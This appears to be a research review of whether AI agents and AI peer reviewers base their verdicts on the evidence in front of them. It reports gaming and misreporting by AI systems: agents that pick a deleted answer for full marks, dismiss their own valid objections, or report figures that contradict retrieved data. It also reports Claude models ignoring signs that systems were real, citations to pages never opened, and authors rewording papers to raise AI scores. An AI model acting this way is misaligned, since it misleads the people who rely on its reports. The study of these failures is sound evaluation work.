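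In one run, Zhang and Li asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, after deleting the correct answer, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark. Across all the questions, only 41% of the Claude agents' answers were correct on the original data, responded when evidence was removed and followed the evidence when it was reversed. Haiku, the least accurate of the three Claude agents, did best on this measure, at 56%.

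Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, so there is little sign that the agents suspected a labelling error, as researchers might if data contradicted well-known biology. Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. With the codes, the agents followed the reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could evidently analyse the data correctly, so their knowledge of the genes had probably overridden the data when the genes were named.

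An agent may even write down the right objection and then dismiss it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running deepseek-v4-pro that claimed to have refuted a hypothesis because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on synthetic data the agent had made. The agent wrote that this data might be harder than real data, which would make the result misleading, but it dismissed the concern for reasons that did not address it. An earlier version of the data, with stronger signals, had produced 100% accuracy.

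Ignoring evidence can have consequences outside a test. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems after being told that they were in a simulation. It found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real. Other copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, were much more likely to recognise the same evidence as real when they saw it without the earlier context.

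## Do AI reviewers respond to the evidence in a paper?

An AI reviewer usually receives the whole paper in its prompt, so unlike a search agent it doesn't have to find the evidence. Its verdict can still fail to depend on that evidence, either because the reviewer misses a flaw or because it mentions the flaw in its review but gives the paper the score it would have given without it. Human reviewers often miss flaws, as the experiments with planted errors showed. Researchers have to compare a model's score with the text of its review to tell which failure occurred.

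### Wrong numbers and missing experiments

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, made this comparison in November 2026. They used 60 papers on machine learning and related fields, all posted online after the training cutoffs of the three reviewers, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each model reviewed five versions of every paper:

- the original
- a version with one wrong number, which contradicted the rest of the paper
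- a version with five wrong numbers
- a version without those five numbers
- a version without the experiments section or any tables

The wrong numbers were plausible, and most differed from the true value by 2 to 4 points. For example, an accuracy of 81.8% might become 84.8%. The rest of the paper still contained the true value or enough information to work it out. Each review ran in a new session, so the models couldn't compare versions. They gave each paper a score from 0 to 100, estimating its percentile among all submissions to a leading conference, with 50 for a typical paper and 75 for a likely acceptance. The table summarises the 1,374 reviews. A negative number means that the score rose.

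| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score with one wrong number | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Fall with five wrong numbers | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Fall with the same five numbers deleted | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Fall with no experiments or tables | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Average difference between two reviews of the original | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Reviews that quoted at least one of the five wrong numbers | 93% | 92% | 98% |

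Five wrong numbers appeared to lower the score very little, although more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them. The drops are probably real, because the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for all three models. But an author with a single review from Haiku or Sonnet couldn't have distinguished this drop from ordinary variation between reviews.

When a paper contained only one wrong number, between 57% and 72% of reviews quoted it. A review could repeat the number in its summary as a genuine result, but a summary of two or three sentences would rarely happen to include that particular number. The AI reviewer had therefore probably detected the contradiction in most of these cases.

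In an earlier pilot, Nguyen and Bagci showed the models the original and the version with five wrong numbers side by side. The models preferred the original in 88% to 94% of pairs, and their reasons showed that they had compared the versions and checked the arithmetic. So they could find the errors and count them against a paper. We can't infer from this how large the penalty should be, because even a trivial error can decide a choice between two otherwise identical papers.

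A small penalty may be right. If a table shows that 84.8% should be 81.8%, a reviewer can reasonably treat the mistake as a typo and ask for a correction. But five contradictions in one paper are a reason to distrust the numbers a reviewer can't check. Nguyen and Bagci didn't ask human reviewers to score the same versions, so we don't know what penalty experts would have given.

The scores for papers with no experiments or tables are harder to defend. Most claims in these papers would have had little support left, yet Haiku's average score hardly changed. Opus responded more, but its 6-point drop would only move a typical paper from the 50th percentile to the 44th. The scale doesn't seem to explain these small changes. In another pilot, Haiku and Sonnet scored papers from 1 to 10, gave most a 4, and barely changed their scores when the experiments were missing.

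The reviewers may have treated the paper as a truncated file. A person who received a paper that jumped from the method to the conclusion would probably ask the editor for the rest, whereas a model that has to return a score might give the authors the benefit of the doubt. Nguyen and Bagci report no check for this. They could search the reviews for complaints about missing sections, then repeat the experiment with a note saying that the file is complete. If the models did assume that the file was truncated, that is more forgivable than failing to notice that the experiments were missing, but their scores were still guesses about evidence they had not seen.

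These small falls also made the preregistered test inconclusive. Before collecting any reviews, Nguyen and Bagci had planned to test whether five wrong numbers lower a paper's score as much as five missing ones, to within 3 points. Equal falls would mean little if a reviewer's score hardly responded to anything, so they decided to count a reviewer only if removing the experiments and tables lowered its score by at least 10 points. None of the three models reached that threshold, so Opus's result didn't count even though it met the 3-point limit.

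### Scoring a paper from its abstract

Another way to remove most of a paper's evidence is to show the model only the title and abstract. Thelwall (2024), in *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models*, did this with 51 of his own articles, which he had scored on the four-level scale of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. ChatGPT scored each article 30 times, and Thelwall compared the average with his own score. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that he and ChatGPT ranked the articles identically.

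| Model | Title and abstract | Full text without tables, figures or references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.674 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.571 | 0.506 |
| GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.675 |

All three models matched Thelwall's scores best when they saw only the title and abstract, although the difference for GPT-4o was negligible. The sample was small and included only his own work. The "full text" also had no tables, so the models did not see all the evidence in either condition.

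ChatGPT could produce a score from much less than an abstract. When Thelwall entered the unfinished title "An experiment to ...", ChatGPT made up the rest and suggested that the imaginary article could deserve 3*, the second-highest grade.

Later tests haven't found a clear advantage for either abstracts or full texts. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) used 58 articles that members of the researchers' own department had rated. Scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash correlated moderately with those ratings, whether the models were given the abstract or the full text. In earlier studies that the paper reviews, ChatGPT tended to do better with abstracts and Gemini with full texts.

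*In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5 mini, on 107,212 articles. In 31 of 34 fields, the model's scores tracked the average quality of each department's work better than citation rates did. But the study didn't compare abstracts with full texts, so it doesn't show whether newer models make better use of a whole paper.

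One explanation for these results is that an abstract gives the question, the approach and the main finding, which may be enough to judge how original and important the work is. Most of the articles in these studies had also passed peer review, so they may have differed less in rigour than in originality. The full text would then add many details that have little to do with the score. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) mentions a similar pattern for the case studies that universities submit to show the wider impact of their research. ChatGPT's scores matched experts' scores better when it was given only the title and summary.

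The other explanation is that the models neglect the evidence even when they have it. GPT-4o's scores from abstracts and from full texts had a correlation of 0.858, so adding the full text didn't change its ranking of the articles much, though it raised the average score from 2.99 to 3.16. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) also found that scores were generally higher with the full text, and suggests that models can't assess complex methods and so assume that a long, detailed methods section is a good one.

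Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models are guessing the scores, not evaluating the papers, because a title and abstract are enough to produce the scores. That conclusion is fair for scores based on abstracts alone, but it doesn't follow that a model with the full text is also guessing, because two different methods can agree equally well with human ratings.

Correlations with human scores can't show whether AI reviewers respond to the evidence, because good abstracts usually come with good papers. A better test would pair the same abstract with either sound or badly flawed experiments. A model that examines the evidence should give the flawed paper a lower score, while a model that relies on the abstract should score both the same. Nguyen and Bagci's version without experiments comes close to this test, and Haiku gave it almost the same average score as the original.

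### Damaging the paper and rewording the abstract

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, used GPT-4o to damage 508 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted in 2024, and then to review the damaged versions. They removed or obscured essential technical details to damage a paper's soundness, exaggerated its claims of novelty to damage its contribution, and added typing errors and disorganised the text to damage its presentation.

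The damage had little effect on the scores. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average overall score fell by 0.07 points when technical details were missing and by 0.04 points for each of the other two kinds of damage. The average soundness score, on a scale from 1 to 4, didn't fall by even 0.01 points when the technical details needed to judge soundness were missing.

Some of GPT-4o's reviews complained that the damaged papers didn't explain their methods enough, but treated this as a problem of presentation. Li and colleagues consider this misclassification their most important finding about the reviewer. The fall in the presentation score was statistically significant, but it rounds to 0.00 points. GPT-4o therefore seems to have noticed the missing details at least some of the time but barely lowered the score for them, much as the Claude models did with wrong numbers. The open models in Alharbi's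 experiment instead missed most of the planted errors.

If an AI reviewer mentions an error but doesn't lower the score for it, an editor who reads the whole review can still decide how serious the error is. A conference that ranks papers by score alone loses that information. If the reviewer never noticed the error, reading the whole review won't help.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o act as a meta-reviewer, which reads the paper, the human reviews and the authors' reply before giving an overall verdict. Changing a favourable review's recommendation to a strong rejection lowered the meta-reviewer's score by as much as 1.65 points, depending on the prompt. Damaging the paper raised the score by 0.06 to 0.48 points. Even typing errors raised it, which is so implausible that something else may have differed between the two conditions. Still, the meta-reviewer could respond more strongly to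 another reviewer's recommendation than to damage in the paper.

*Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) kept the evidence in 300 ICLR papers the same and reworded only the abstracts. It used six strategies, including making the language more complex, exaggerating claims and emphasizing how hard the research had been. Seven AI reviewers, including GPT-4o mini and several systems designed for reviewing papers, then scored the altered papers.

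Average scores mostly fell slightly, with changes between −0.22 and +0.01 points. But papers that had originally scored below a reviewer's average tended to gain points, and papers above the average tended to lose them. For instance, when the language was more complex, the system OpenReviewer raised low-scoring papers by 0.59 points and lowered high-scoring papers by 0.53. Chen and colleagues conclude that reviewers are especially vulnerable to persuasive wording in weak papers.

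A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. Suppose a reviewer would give a paper 5.5 on average across many equally good wordings of its abstract, but happens to give the original wording a 5. A new wording will probably score closer to 5.5, even if it is no more persuasive. For the same reason, a paper whose original wording scored above its average will tend to lose points. Chen and colleagues say they ruled this out by switching off the randomness in the models' answers, but that only ensures that the same wording always gets the same score. They would also need to test neutral rewordings. The results do show that scores depend on wording, but not that weak papers benefit from persuasion in particular.

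Authors can exploit this sensitivity by trying several wordings and keeping the one that scores best. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) describes an experiment by Kaneko that repeatedly reworded the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, using the review scores as feedback. Scores from three models rose, although the rest of each paper stayed the same. The paper also describes an experiment in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 papers to make their novelty claims sound more assertive or more cautious. Assertive versions generally scored higher and cautious ones lower, though the effects varied between the five reviewing models.

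Kousha and Thelwall's own study found a similar pattern without changing any text. Among about 99,000 published articles, those whose abstracts contained phrases such as "the first attempt" scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on the REF's four-level scale. Some of these articles may have been more original, so the phrases didn't necessarily cause the higher scores.

### Predicting acceptance and screening papers

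A program can predict a conference's decisions better than chance without understanding the evidence. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained a simple statistical model on features such as a paper's length, its sentence length and how often it refers to figures. The model correctly predicted 61.1% of decisions on a test set of ICLR papers, half of which had been accepted. Longer papers were more likely to be accepted.

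Models that read the whole paper did only slightly better. GPT-5.5 got about 64% right, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best general-purpose model, got 65.6%. Konan and colleagues trained their own model on images of the pages and reached 68.3%. Accuracy was still 66.1% when they shrank ten pages into a single image, in which the underlying model could read only about 30% of the text.

These results don't show that GPT-5.5 judges papers by their length. The simple features also partly reflect the evidence, since papers with more experiments are probably longer and have more figures. Human decisions are also partly random. Experiments at NeurIPS found that a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first accepted, and Konan and colleagues estimate that even an ideal predictor would get only about 80% right on their balanced test. Still, a model can agree with human decisions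 well above chance without checking any results, so agreement alone is weak evidence of careful reviewing.

The same caution applies to first-pass scoring, in which a model scores every submission before people review it. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) tested AIPR, a commercial system he owns, on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, and fixed the hypotheses before comparing any scores with the decisions. Running on GPT-5.4 mini, the system had an AUC of 0.82 for telling accepted papers from rejected ones (guessing gives 0.5). The conference had rejected about 90% of the lowest-scoring fifth, compared with half of the whole sample.

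AIPR's elaborate procedure may have added little to this. On a subset of 100 papers, it reached an AUC of 0.87 with the larger GPT-5.4, while the same model with a one-paragraph prompt reached 0.80. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real advantage. AIPR's scores were much more consistent when Georgantas repeated the review, though this doesn't show that they were correct.

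In Konan and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 had an AUC of only about 0.69 on ICLR papers. Part of the gap between this and Georgantas's result may come from how the researchers chose and prepared the papers. A third of the accepted papers in Georgantas's sample were oral presentations, the highest tier, which are easier to tell from rejected papers. Konan and colleagues used versions that authors could revise after seeing their reviews, so the most obvious flaws in some rejected papers may already have been fixed.

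These results support having a person take a second look at low-scoring papers, as Georgantas recommends, but not automatic desk rejection. ICLR had accepted six of the 59 papers in the lowest-scoring group, and those six were 4% of all the accepted papers in the sample. The conference had 19,490 papers under review in 2026, and Georgantas puts its acceptance rate at 27.4%. An automatic cutoff with the same error rate would therefore reject roughly 200 papers that the conference would otherwise have accepted.

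Georgantas also examined the weak papers that scored too well. Many looked competent but made too small a contribution, or had a defect that the system could find only by running an experiment or working through a proof. First-pass scoring seems best at finding papers that look weak, and authors can use a language model to improve how a paper looks. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR 2026 already used language models to screen papers before review.

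### AI reviewers compared with human experts

The strongest argument for AI reviewers is that they agree with experts about as much as experts agree with each other. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with experts paid by The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research in economics and social science. The model and the experts rated 45 papers on the same criteria.

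GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average human rating, while pairs of human experts had a correlation of 0.43 with each other. This comparison favors the model, because an average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's. After adjusting for that, Klotzbücher and colleagues estimated the model's correlation at 0.44, almost the same as the experts'. GPT-5 Pro was far cheaper than the experts, at several dollars per paper.

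Agreement was weaker on how well the evidence supported a paper's claims, the criterion closest to the question here. GPT-5 Pro's correlation with the human average was 0.39, slightly below the 0.40 between pairs of experts even before any adjustment. The model also avoided extreme ratings, and it found many more of the experts' main criticisms in some papers than in others.

The model may have learned about some of these papers or their authors in training, although its prompt instructed it to ignore such knowledge. Researchers could estimate how much it relied on the evidence by having it rate the same 45 papers from their abstracts alone. If the correlation stayed near 0.52, its agreement with the experts would be a poor indication of whether it had examined the evidence.

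People who have received AI reviews often find them useful. Baumann and colleagues describe a trial at the 2026 AAAI conference, which provided AI reviews alongside human ones. Survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. The AI reviewers may have been better at noticing problems than at judging their importance.

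Baumann and colleagues argue that current AI systems should not write reviews at all, partly because their reviews are too similar. They compared human and AI reviews of 60 ICLR papers by converting each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for two human reviews. AI reviews of different papers were also unusually similar. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Such a question fits almost any paper, which suggests that the reviewer may not have engaged closely with the one under review.

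Their second reason is that authors can easily raise the scores. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper and its AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The new versions scored 0.45 points higher on average, without any new experiments. Some of the gain could be deserved, because a clearer paper makes its existing evidence easier to assess. But a reviewer that rewards polish and hardly penalises missing experiments, as Haiku did, gives authors a reason to work on the writing instead of the research.

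Human scores also predicted ICLR's decisions better than scores from AI-written reviews did, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.71 on 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review. This is weaker evidence against AI reviewers than it seems, because people submitted the AI-written reviews as their own and may have chosen some of the scores themselves. The people making the decisions also read the reviews, so human scores may have influenced the decisions as well as predicted them. A fairer comparison would use an outcome that doesn't depend on the reviews, such as whether other researchers can reproduce a paper's results.

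## How can the process behind an AI critique be evaluated?

A model can reach a correct verdict from memory, from the author's name or by luck, so a correct verdict doesn't show that it used the evidence. Process-level evaluation judges how a model reached its verdict as well as whether the verdict is right. Most evaluations of AI reviewers assess only the finished review. In the methods surveyed in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), people or other models rate a review, or researchers compare it with a human-written one.

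### What a correct verdict can hide

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six research agents on 25 answerable questions and 25 altered to have no answer. Salesforce's agent had the highest overall accuracy, 40%. It correctly reported no answer for 80% of the altered questions but got none of the answerable ones right. An agent that refused every question without searching would have scored 50%.

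For *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) gave 230 real financial requests to 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that supplies a model's tools and controls what enters its context. They then broke each answer into individual claims and checked separately whether each claim was true and whether the agent's own trace supported it.

Counting only false claims would miss how often GPT-6 Astra went beyond its sources. Only 0.9% of its answers contained a false claim with no support in the trace, but 14.78% of its claims were true and unsupported, so they presumably came from memory. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a harness called Pi, 41.7% of answers contained false, unsupported claims, while only 1.48% of claims were true but unsupported.

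An answer's quality is also a poor indicator of whether the model looked anything up. Claude Opus 5.5 made no recorded tool calls for 56.5% of the requests in one harness and 5.7% in another, yet its average quality scores were 83.1 and 84.9 out of 100. Some of the requests were general knowledge questions that may not have needed a search.

Even when the trace contains the right evidence, the answer may contradict it. Kimi K3 retrieved prices implying that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had fallen about 17% since the start of the year, then reported a rise of 16.6%.

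### Logging each step separately

In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that checked scientific claims against a collection of abstracts. They kept separate records of the documents the agent retrieved, the documents it read, the sentences it cited, its actions and its verdict. They then altered the relevance scores in its search results, using numerical errors they had recorded on faulty computer chips, and compared each altered run with an unaltered one. They also ran the unaltered version twice to see how much the results varied without any alteration.

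The table shows results for 27 combinations of a claim and a set of altered scores, repeated in eight batches. It counts only the comparisons in which every run finished.

| | Qwen3.5-4B (208 comparisons) | Gemma 3 4B (152 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read different documents | 1 | 32 |
| Agent cited different sentences | 25 | 35 |
| Agent gave a different verdict | 0 | 0 |
| Any difference between the two unaltered runs | 0 | 0 |

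In two runs, Gemma judged a claim about a chemical pathway in the death of nerve cells. It cited a sentence about how cells recycle their own parts in one run and a sentence about sensing the size of microbes in the other. Neither sentence supported the claim, but both runs returned the correct verdict, "supported", so an evaluator who checked only the verdict would have scored both as fully correct.

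The verdict can also change while the rest of the log stays the same. With a different prompt, the altered scores changed Gemma's verdict on this claim, but Gemma still read the same documents and cited the same sentences.

These agents did need some text to reach a verdict other than "not enough information". When Yi and colleagues kept the original prompt but hid the titles and abstracts, every run ended in "not enough information". This changed the verdict in 57 of 81 comparisons for Qwen and 28 of 40 for Gemma. In the rest, the agents had already given that answer with the full text.

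Both models are small, and the repeatable changes involved only two claims. Yi and colleagues had also chosen the 27 combinations because the altered scores changed the search results. In a separate 382 comparisons chosen without this condition, the altered scores changed the citations in five cases, but repeating the unaltered run changed them in eight. Without the repeat, someone could easily have attributed the five changes to the altered scores.

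### Splitting a review into stages

In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided peer review into a summary, a critique, suggestions and a decision. They took papers and human reviews from three collections and had models write their own versions of the first three stages. A model then used different combinations of this material to decide whether to accept each paper. The table gives the macro F1 scores for their main model, Qwen2.5-14B. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the reference decisions.

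| What the model saw | PeerRead | NLPeer | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 0.235 | 0.347 | 0.281 |
| Human summary, critique and suggestions | 0.649 | 0.683 | 0.715 |
| Its own summary, critique and suggestions | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.556 |
| Paper and human stages | 0.491 | 0.513 | 0.627 |
| Paper and its own stages | 0.238 | 0.347 | 0.291 |

The scores in the first row are almost exactly what a model would get by accepting every paper. The model scored higher when it saw only its own critique and the other stages it had written. When the prompt also included the paper, its score fell back to about the earlier level, so its criticisms apparently had almost no influence on the decision.

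Yuan and colleagues also had another model rate how well the stages of each review fitted together, on a scale from 1 to 5. The critiques fitted the summaries (about 4.0) and the suggestions addressed the critiques (about 5.0), but the critiques and suggestions gave little support to the decisions, with average ratings of only 1.31 to 1.41.

The model could respond to criticism that was blunt enough. Adding a statement supporting rejection to the critique changed 98.7% to 99.7% of decisions, even with the paper in the prompt. The model's own critiques may have been too mild, or too similar from paper to paper, to have this effect. But the added statement was close to an instruction to reject, so the result doesn't show that the model weighed the criticism.

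The human stages led to better decisions with all five general-purpose models tested, including GPT-4.1. But the comparison measures how well a critique predicts a decision, not how carefully the reviewer examined the paper. A post-rationalized critique could predict the decision very well. Human reviewers may decide that they dislike a paper and then write a harsh critique to match, and a model could infer the decision from the tone. For NLPeer, which had no official decisions, the researchers even derived the decisions from the human reviewers' scores.

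### Auditing a whole research trace

Zhan and colleagues looked for errors throughout the work of six research agents, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. They reconstructed each trace from what the agent's web interface displayed, broke it into single actions and claims, and checked for four kinds of error:

- claims that the retrieved documents, or the particular documents cited, did not support
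- relevant evidence that the agent retrieved but did not use
- plans that misread the request or left out part of it
- actions that built on an earlier unsupported claim

Depending on the agent, 9.8% to 15.1% of claims had no support in anything it had retrieved. For another 7.5% to 21.4%, the agent had cited the wrong document. Actions that built on earlier unsupported claims were rare, at no more than 1.8%. These rates probably overstate the errors in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues mostly chose questions on which two other agents had made many errors.

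The agents used much more of what they found early than of what they found late, even when the later documents were more relevant. They may have settled on a view early and stopped paying attention. But the audit counts a passage as used only if it supports one of the agent's claims, so it may count a page as ignored even if reading it led the agent to drop a mistaken claim.

An audit also depends on what the company displays. Grok's interface did not show its planning, so Zhan and colleagues could not check Grok for mistaken plans or for actions that built on earlier errors.

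### Linking claims to sources

A log of searches and page visits doesn't show which source is supposed to support which claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that agents record these links in a graph, which runs from sources through steps of reasoning to claims. They define provenance coverage as the share of claims with a complete path back to a source:

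coverage = claims with a complete path / all claims

Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source actually supports the claim. A checking model gives each pair of a claim and a cited source a support score between 0 and 1, and the pair passes if its score exceeds a chosen threshold:

soundness = claim–source pairs above the threshold / all claim–source pairs

In the paper's example, an agent uses four sources to make three claims about whether retrieval makes language models more accurate. Only one claim has a complete path, so coverage is 1/3. Only one of the four claim–source pairs scores above 0.5, so soundness is 1/4. An agent could have high coverage and low soundness if it linked every claim to a real paper that didn't support it.

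Rasheed and colleagues propose this as a standard but did not measure any agents with it. The main difficulty is that the agent builds the graph itself, so a verdict justified only after it was reached could still get perfect scores on both measures.

### Checking the browsing history

A simpler check is whether the agent ever visited the pages it cites. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam et al., 2026) includes this check in a benchmark of 110 office tasks, such as researching a topic and making slides about it. Because a model might complete a task from memory, a program opens the pages in the agent's browsing history and checks whether the finished document's information could have come from them. If the task asks for citations, the program also checks that the cited sources appear in the history.

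The best agent the researchers tested, Perplexity's Comet, does not provide its browsing history. They did these checks by hand and counted 114 of the 189 as failures because they had no trace for those tasks and could not score them. This may penalise an agent that did visit the pages, but leaving such cases out would reward companies for hiding the trace.

Many citations would fail a strict version of this check. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened only 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 only 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet can support a simple fact, so a citation to an unopened page isn't necessarily wrong, but the model can't have considered any limitations mentioned further down the page.

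Putting the full documents in the prompt helped only a little. Singha Roy and colleagues rated how far each report's conclusions overstated the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. With the full documents, Luna's average fell from 1.95 to 1.80 and Sonnet's from 2.54 to 2.38. When the prompt also told the models to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, Luna's average fell to 1.52 and Sonnet's to 1.78.

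### A combined protocol

Each of these measures covers part of the process, so the protocol below combines them with the reruns from earlier experiments. It uses the same set of critiques to test access, order and dependence.

| Step | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a closed-book verdict on the bare claim, with search switched off | Which way the model leans without the evidence | The final verdict may match because the evidence agrees with the model's memory |
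| Check which sources the model opened, and when | Whether it had access before it wrote its verdict | It may have ignored an opened page, or settled on a verdict earlier without writing it down |
| Rerun with the source unchanged | How much the verdict varies by chance | A stable verdict may come from memory |
| Rerun with the source reversed | Whether the verdict depends on the source | The model may reject the new version because it looks implausible |
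| Rerun with a different author or institution | Whether reputation changes the verdict | The model may recognise the real author |
| Compare the written criticism with the score | Whether the stated reasons fit the verdict | The model may have written the reasons to fit |

The nearest equivalent to a closed-book verdict on a paper is a score based on the title alone, because the abstract already reports the main result. The closed-book verdict also helps the evaluator choose informative cases, where the source contradicts the model's existing view.

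The unchanged rerun should be as close as possible to the other reruns. If the evaluator shuffles the sources when reversing one of them, some changes in the critique may come from the new order. Pavlíček and colleagues measured this kind of noise by asking the same model about each claim five times, with the same passages in a different order each time. Several unchanged reruns are better than one, because a single rerun gives only a rough estimate of the noise.

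An evaluator who reverses a source also has to remove any verdict the model could copy. Fact-checking articles, like the PolitiFact summaries, usually state one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* has GPT-4o-mini remove every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict before the article is altered. For a search agent, the evaluator also has to change the snippets and any other pages that repeat the original fact.

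Each rerun should start in a new session. In another experiment by Yi and colleagues, an agent used faulty predictions to choose which drug candidates to test for heart risks, and the errors changed 39 of its decisions. Replacing the faulty file after the agent had read it corrected none of them. Returning the agent to its state before it read the file and giving it reliable scores corrected all 39. An evaluator who swaps a source partway through a session may therefore still be measuring the effect of the first version.

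Another model can compare the criticism with the score, as in Yuan and colleagues' benchmark. *VERDI* (2026) describes a cheaper method for verdicts with step-by-step reasons. It calculates the share of the steps with a conclusion of their own that agree with the final verdict:

alignment = steps that agree with the verdict / steps that reach a conclusion

If a fact-check concludes that four of five parts of a claim have support but returns "false", the alignment is 0.2. The verdict could still be correct, because one false part can make the whole claim false, so a low score is a reason to look more closely. *VERDI* also catches invented quotations by comparing quotations in the reasoning with the source text. Neither check can detect a well-written post-rationalization, where every step agrees with the verdict and every quotation is real.

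### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator collects 100 critiques from one model, each with a verdict on a claim and one main source. According to the traces, the model opened the source in 80 cases and gave the other 20 verdicts without opening it.

The evaluator reruns the model on those 80 cases with the source unchanged, and 8 verdicts change. The evaluator then reruns it with the source reversed, and 50 change.

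| | Number of critiques |
|---|---|
| Model never opened the source | 20 |
| Model opened the source, and reversing it did not change the verdict | 30 |
| Model opened the source, and reversing it changed the verdict | 50 |
| Total | 100 |

About 8 of the 50 changes would probably have happened anyway, so the evaluator can attribute about 50 − 8 = 42 to the source. This estimate doesn't identify which verdicts changed because of the reversal. With only 80 cases, chance could move it by about ten in either direction.

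The subtraction may also be slightly too harsh. Suppose that every verdict that depends on the source changes when the source is reversed, and that 10% of the others change by chance. If *x* verdicts depend on the source, then

*x* + 0.1 × (80 − *x*) = 50

which gives *x* ≈ 47. On either calculation, the source influenced fewer than half of the 100 verdicts. The original verdicts could still all have been correct, in which case an ordinary accuracy test would have given the model a perfect score.

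The closed-book verdicts, which the model gave before it saw the source, help explain the 30 verdicts that did not respond. If 27 of the 30 match the closed-book verdicts, the model probably relied on memory, which may be reasonable if the claim is well established. If few match, something else in the prompt, such as another source or the author's name, probably produced the verdict.

Suppose the evaluator also changes the author's name in the same 80 cases, and 9 verdicts change. That is only one more than in the unchanged rerun, so there is no good evidence that the name mattered.

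### Opening pages for show

A measure becomes less informative if developers train models to do well on it. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes a training set-up in which an agent may cite only pages it has successfully visited. The agent could still decide on its answer first, then open a page that agrees and cite it. Its browsing history would look the same as if it had learned the answer from the page. There is no evidence that these agents do this.

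A model can't pass the reversal test by opening pages and ignoring them, because its verdict has to change when the sources are altered. But a model trained on that test might learn to agree with whatever it reads. Evaluators should include some sources that a careful judge would reject, such as an anonymous post that contradicts several good studies, and check that the model does not follow them. They should also vary how they alter the sources, so that a model can't learn to recognise the test.

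### Who can run these tests

None of the six steps requires access to the model's activations. Using probes to look for a verdict the model formed before writing anything does require that access, so only the company or someone running an open model can do it.

An outsider with ordinary access can ask the model to judge a claim from memory if the service lets them turn search off. They can also supply a paper for review, then repeat the review with the paper unchanged, with its findings reversed, and under another name, comparing the criticism with the score each time. This takes at least four reviews per paper, plus the work of writing a believable reversed version.

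Search agents are harder to test from outside. Outsiders have to get a complete trace from the company or whoever runs the harness, unless the system keeps an evidence log that users can see. Reversing a source on the live web is also impractical, because they can't change what the search engine returns. They would need a version of the agent whose search tool they control, and that version may not behave exactly like the public product.

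## Can models be made to examine the evidence first?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to set out the evidence before it gives a verdict. Stricter remedies take the model through a fixed procedure, run checks that it can't skip, or change what it sees. Researchers have tried several of these, but they rarely measured whether the verdict then depended more on the evidence.

### Notes before the verdict

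In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested an instruction of this kind called Proof-Before-Preference. A model compares two summaries of the same document. It first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It can't edit these notes later. It then scores both summaries using only the notes, and the total scores determine whether it prefers the first, the second or neither.

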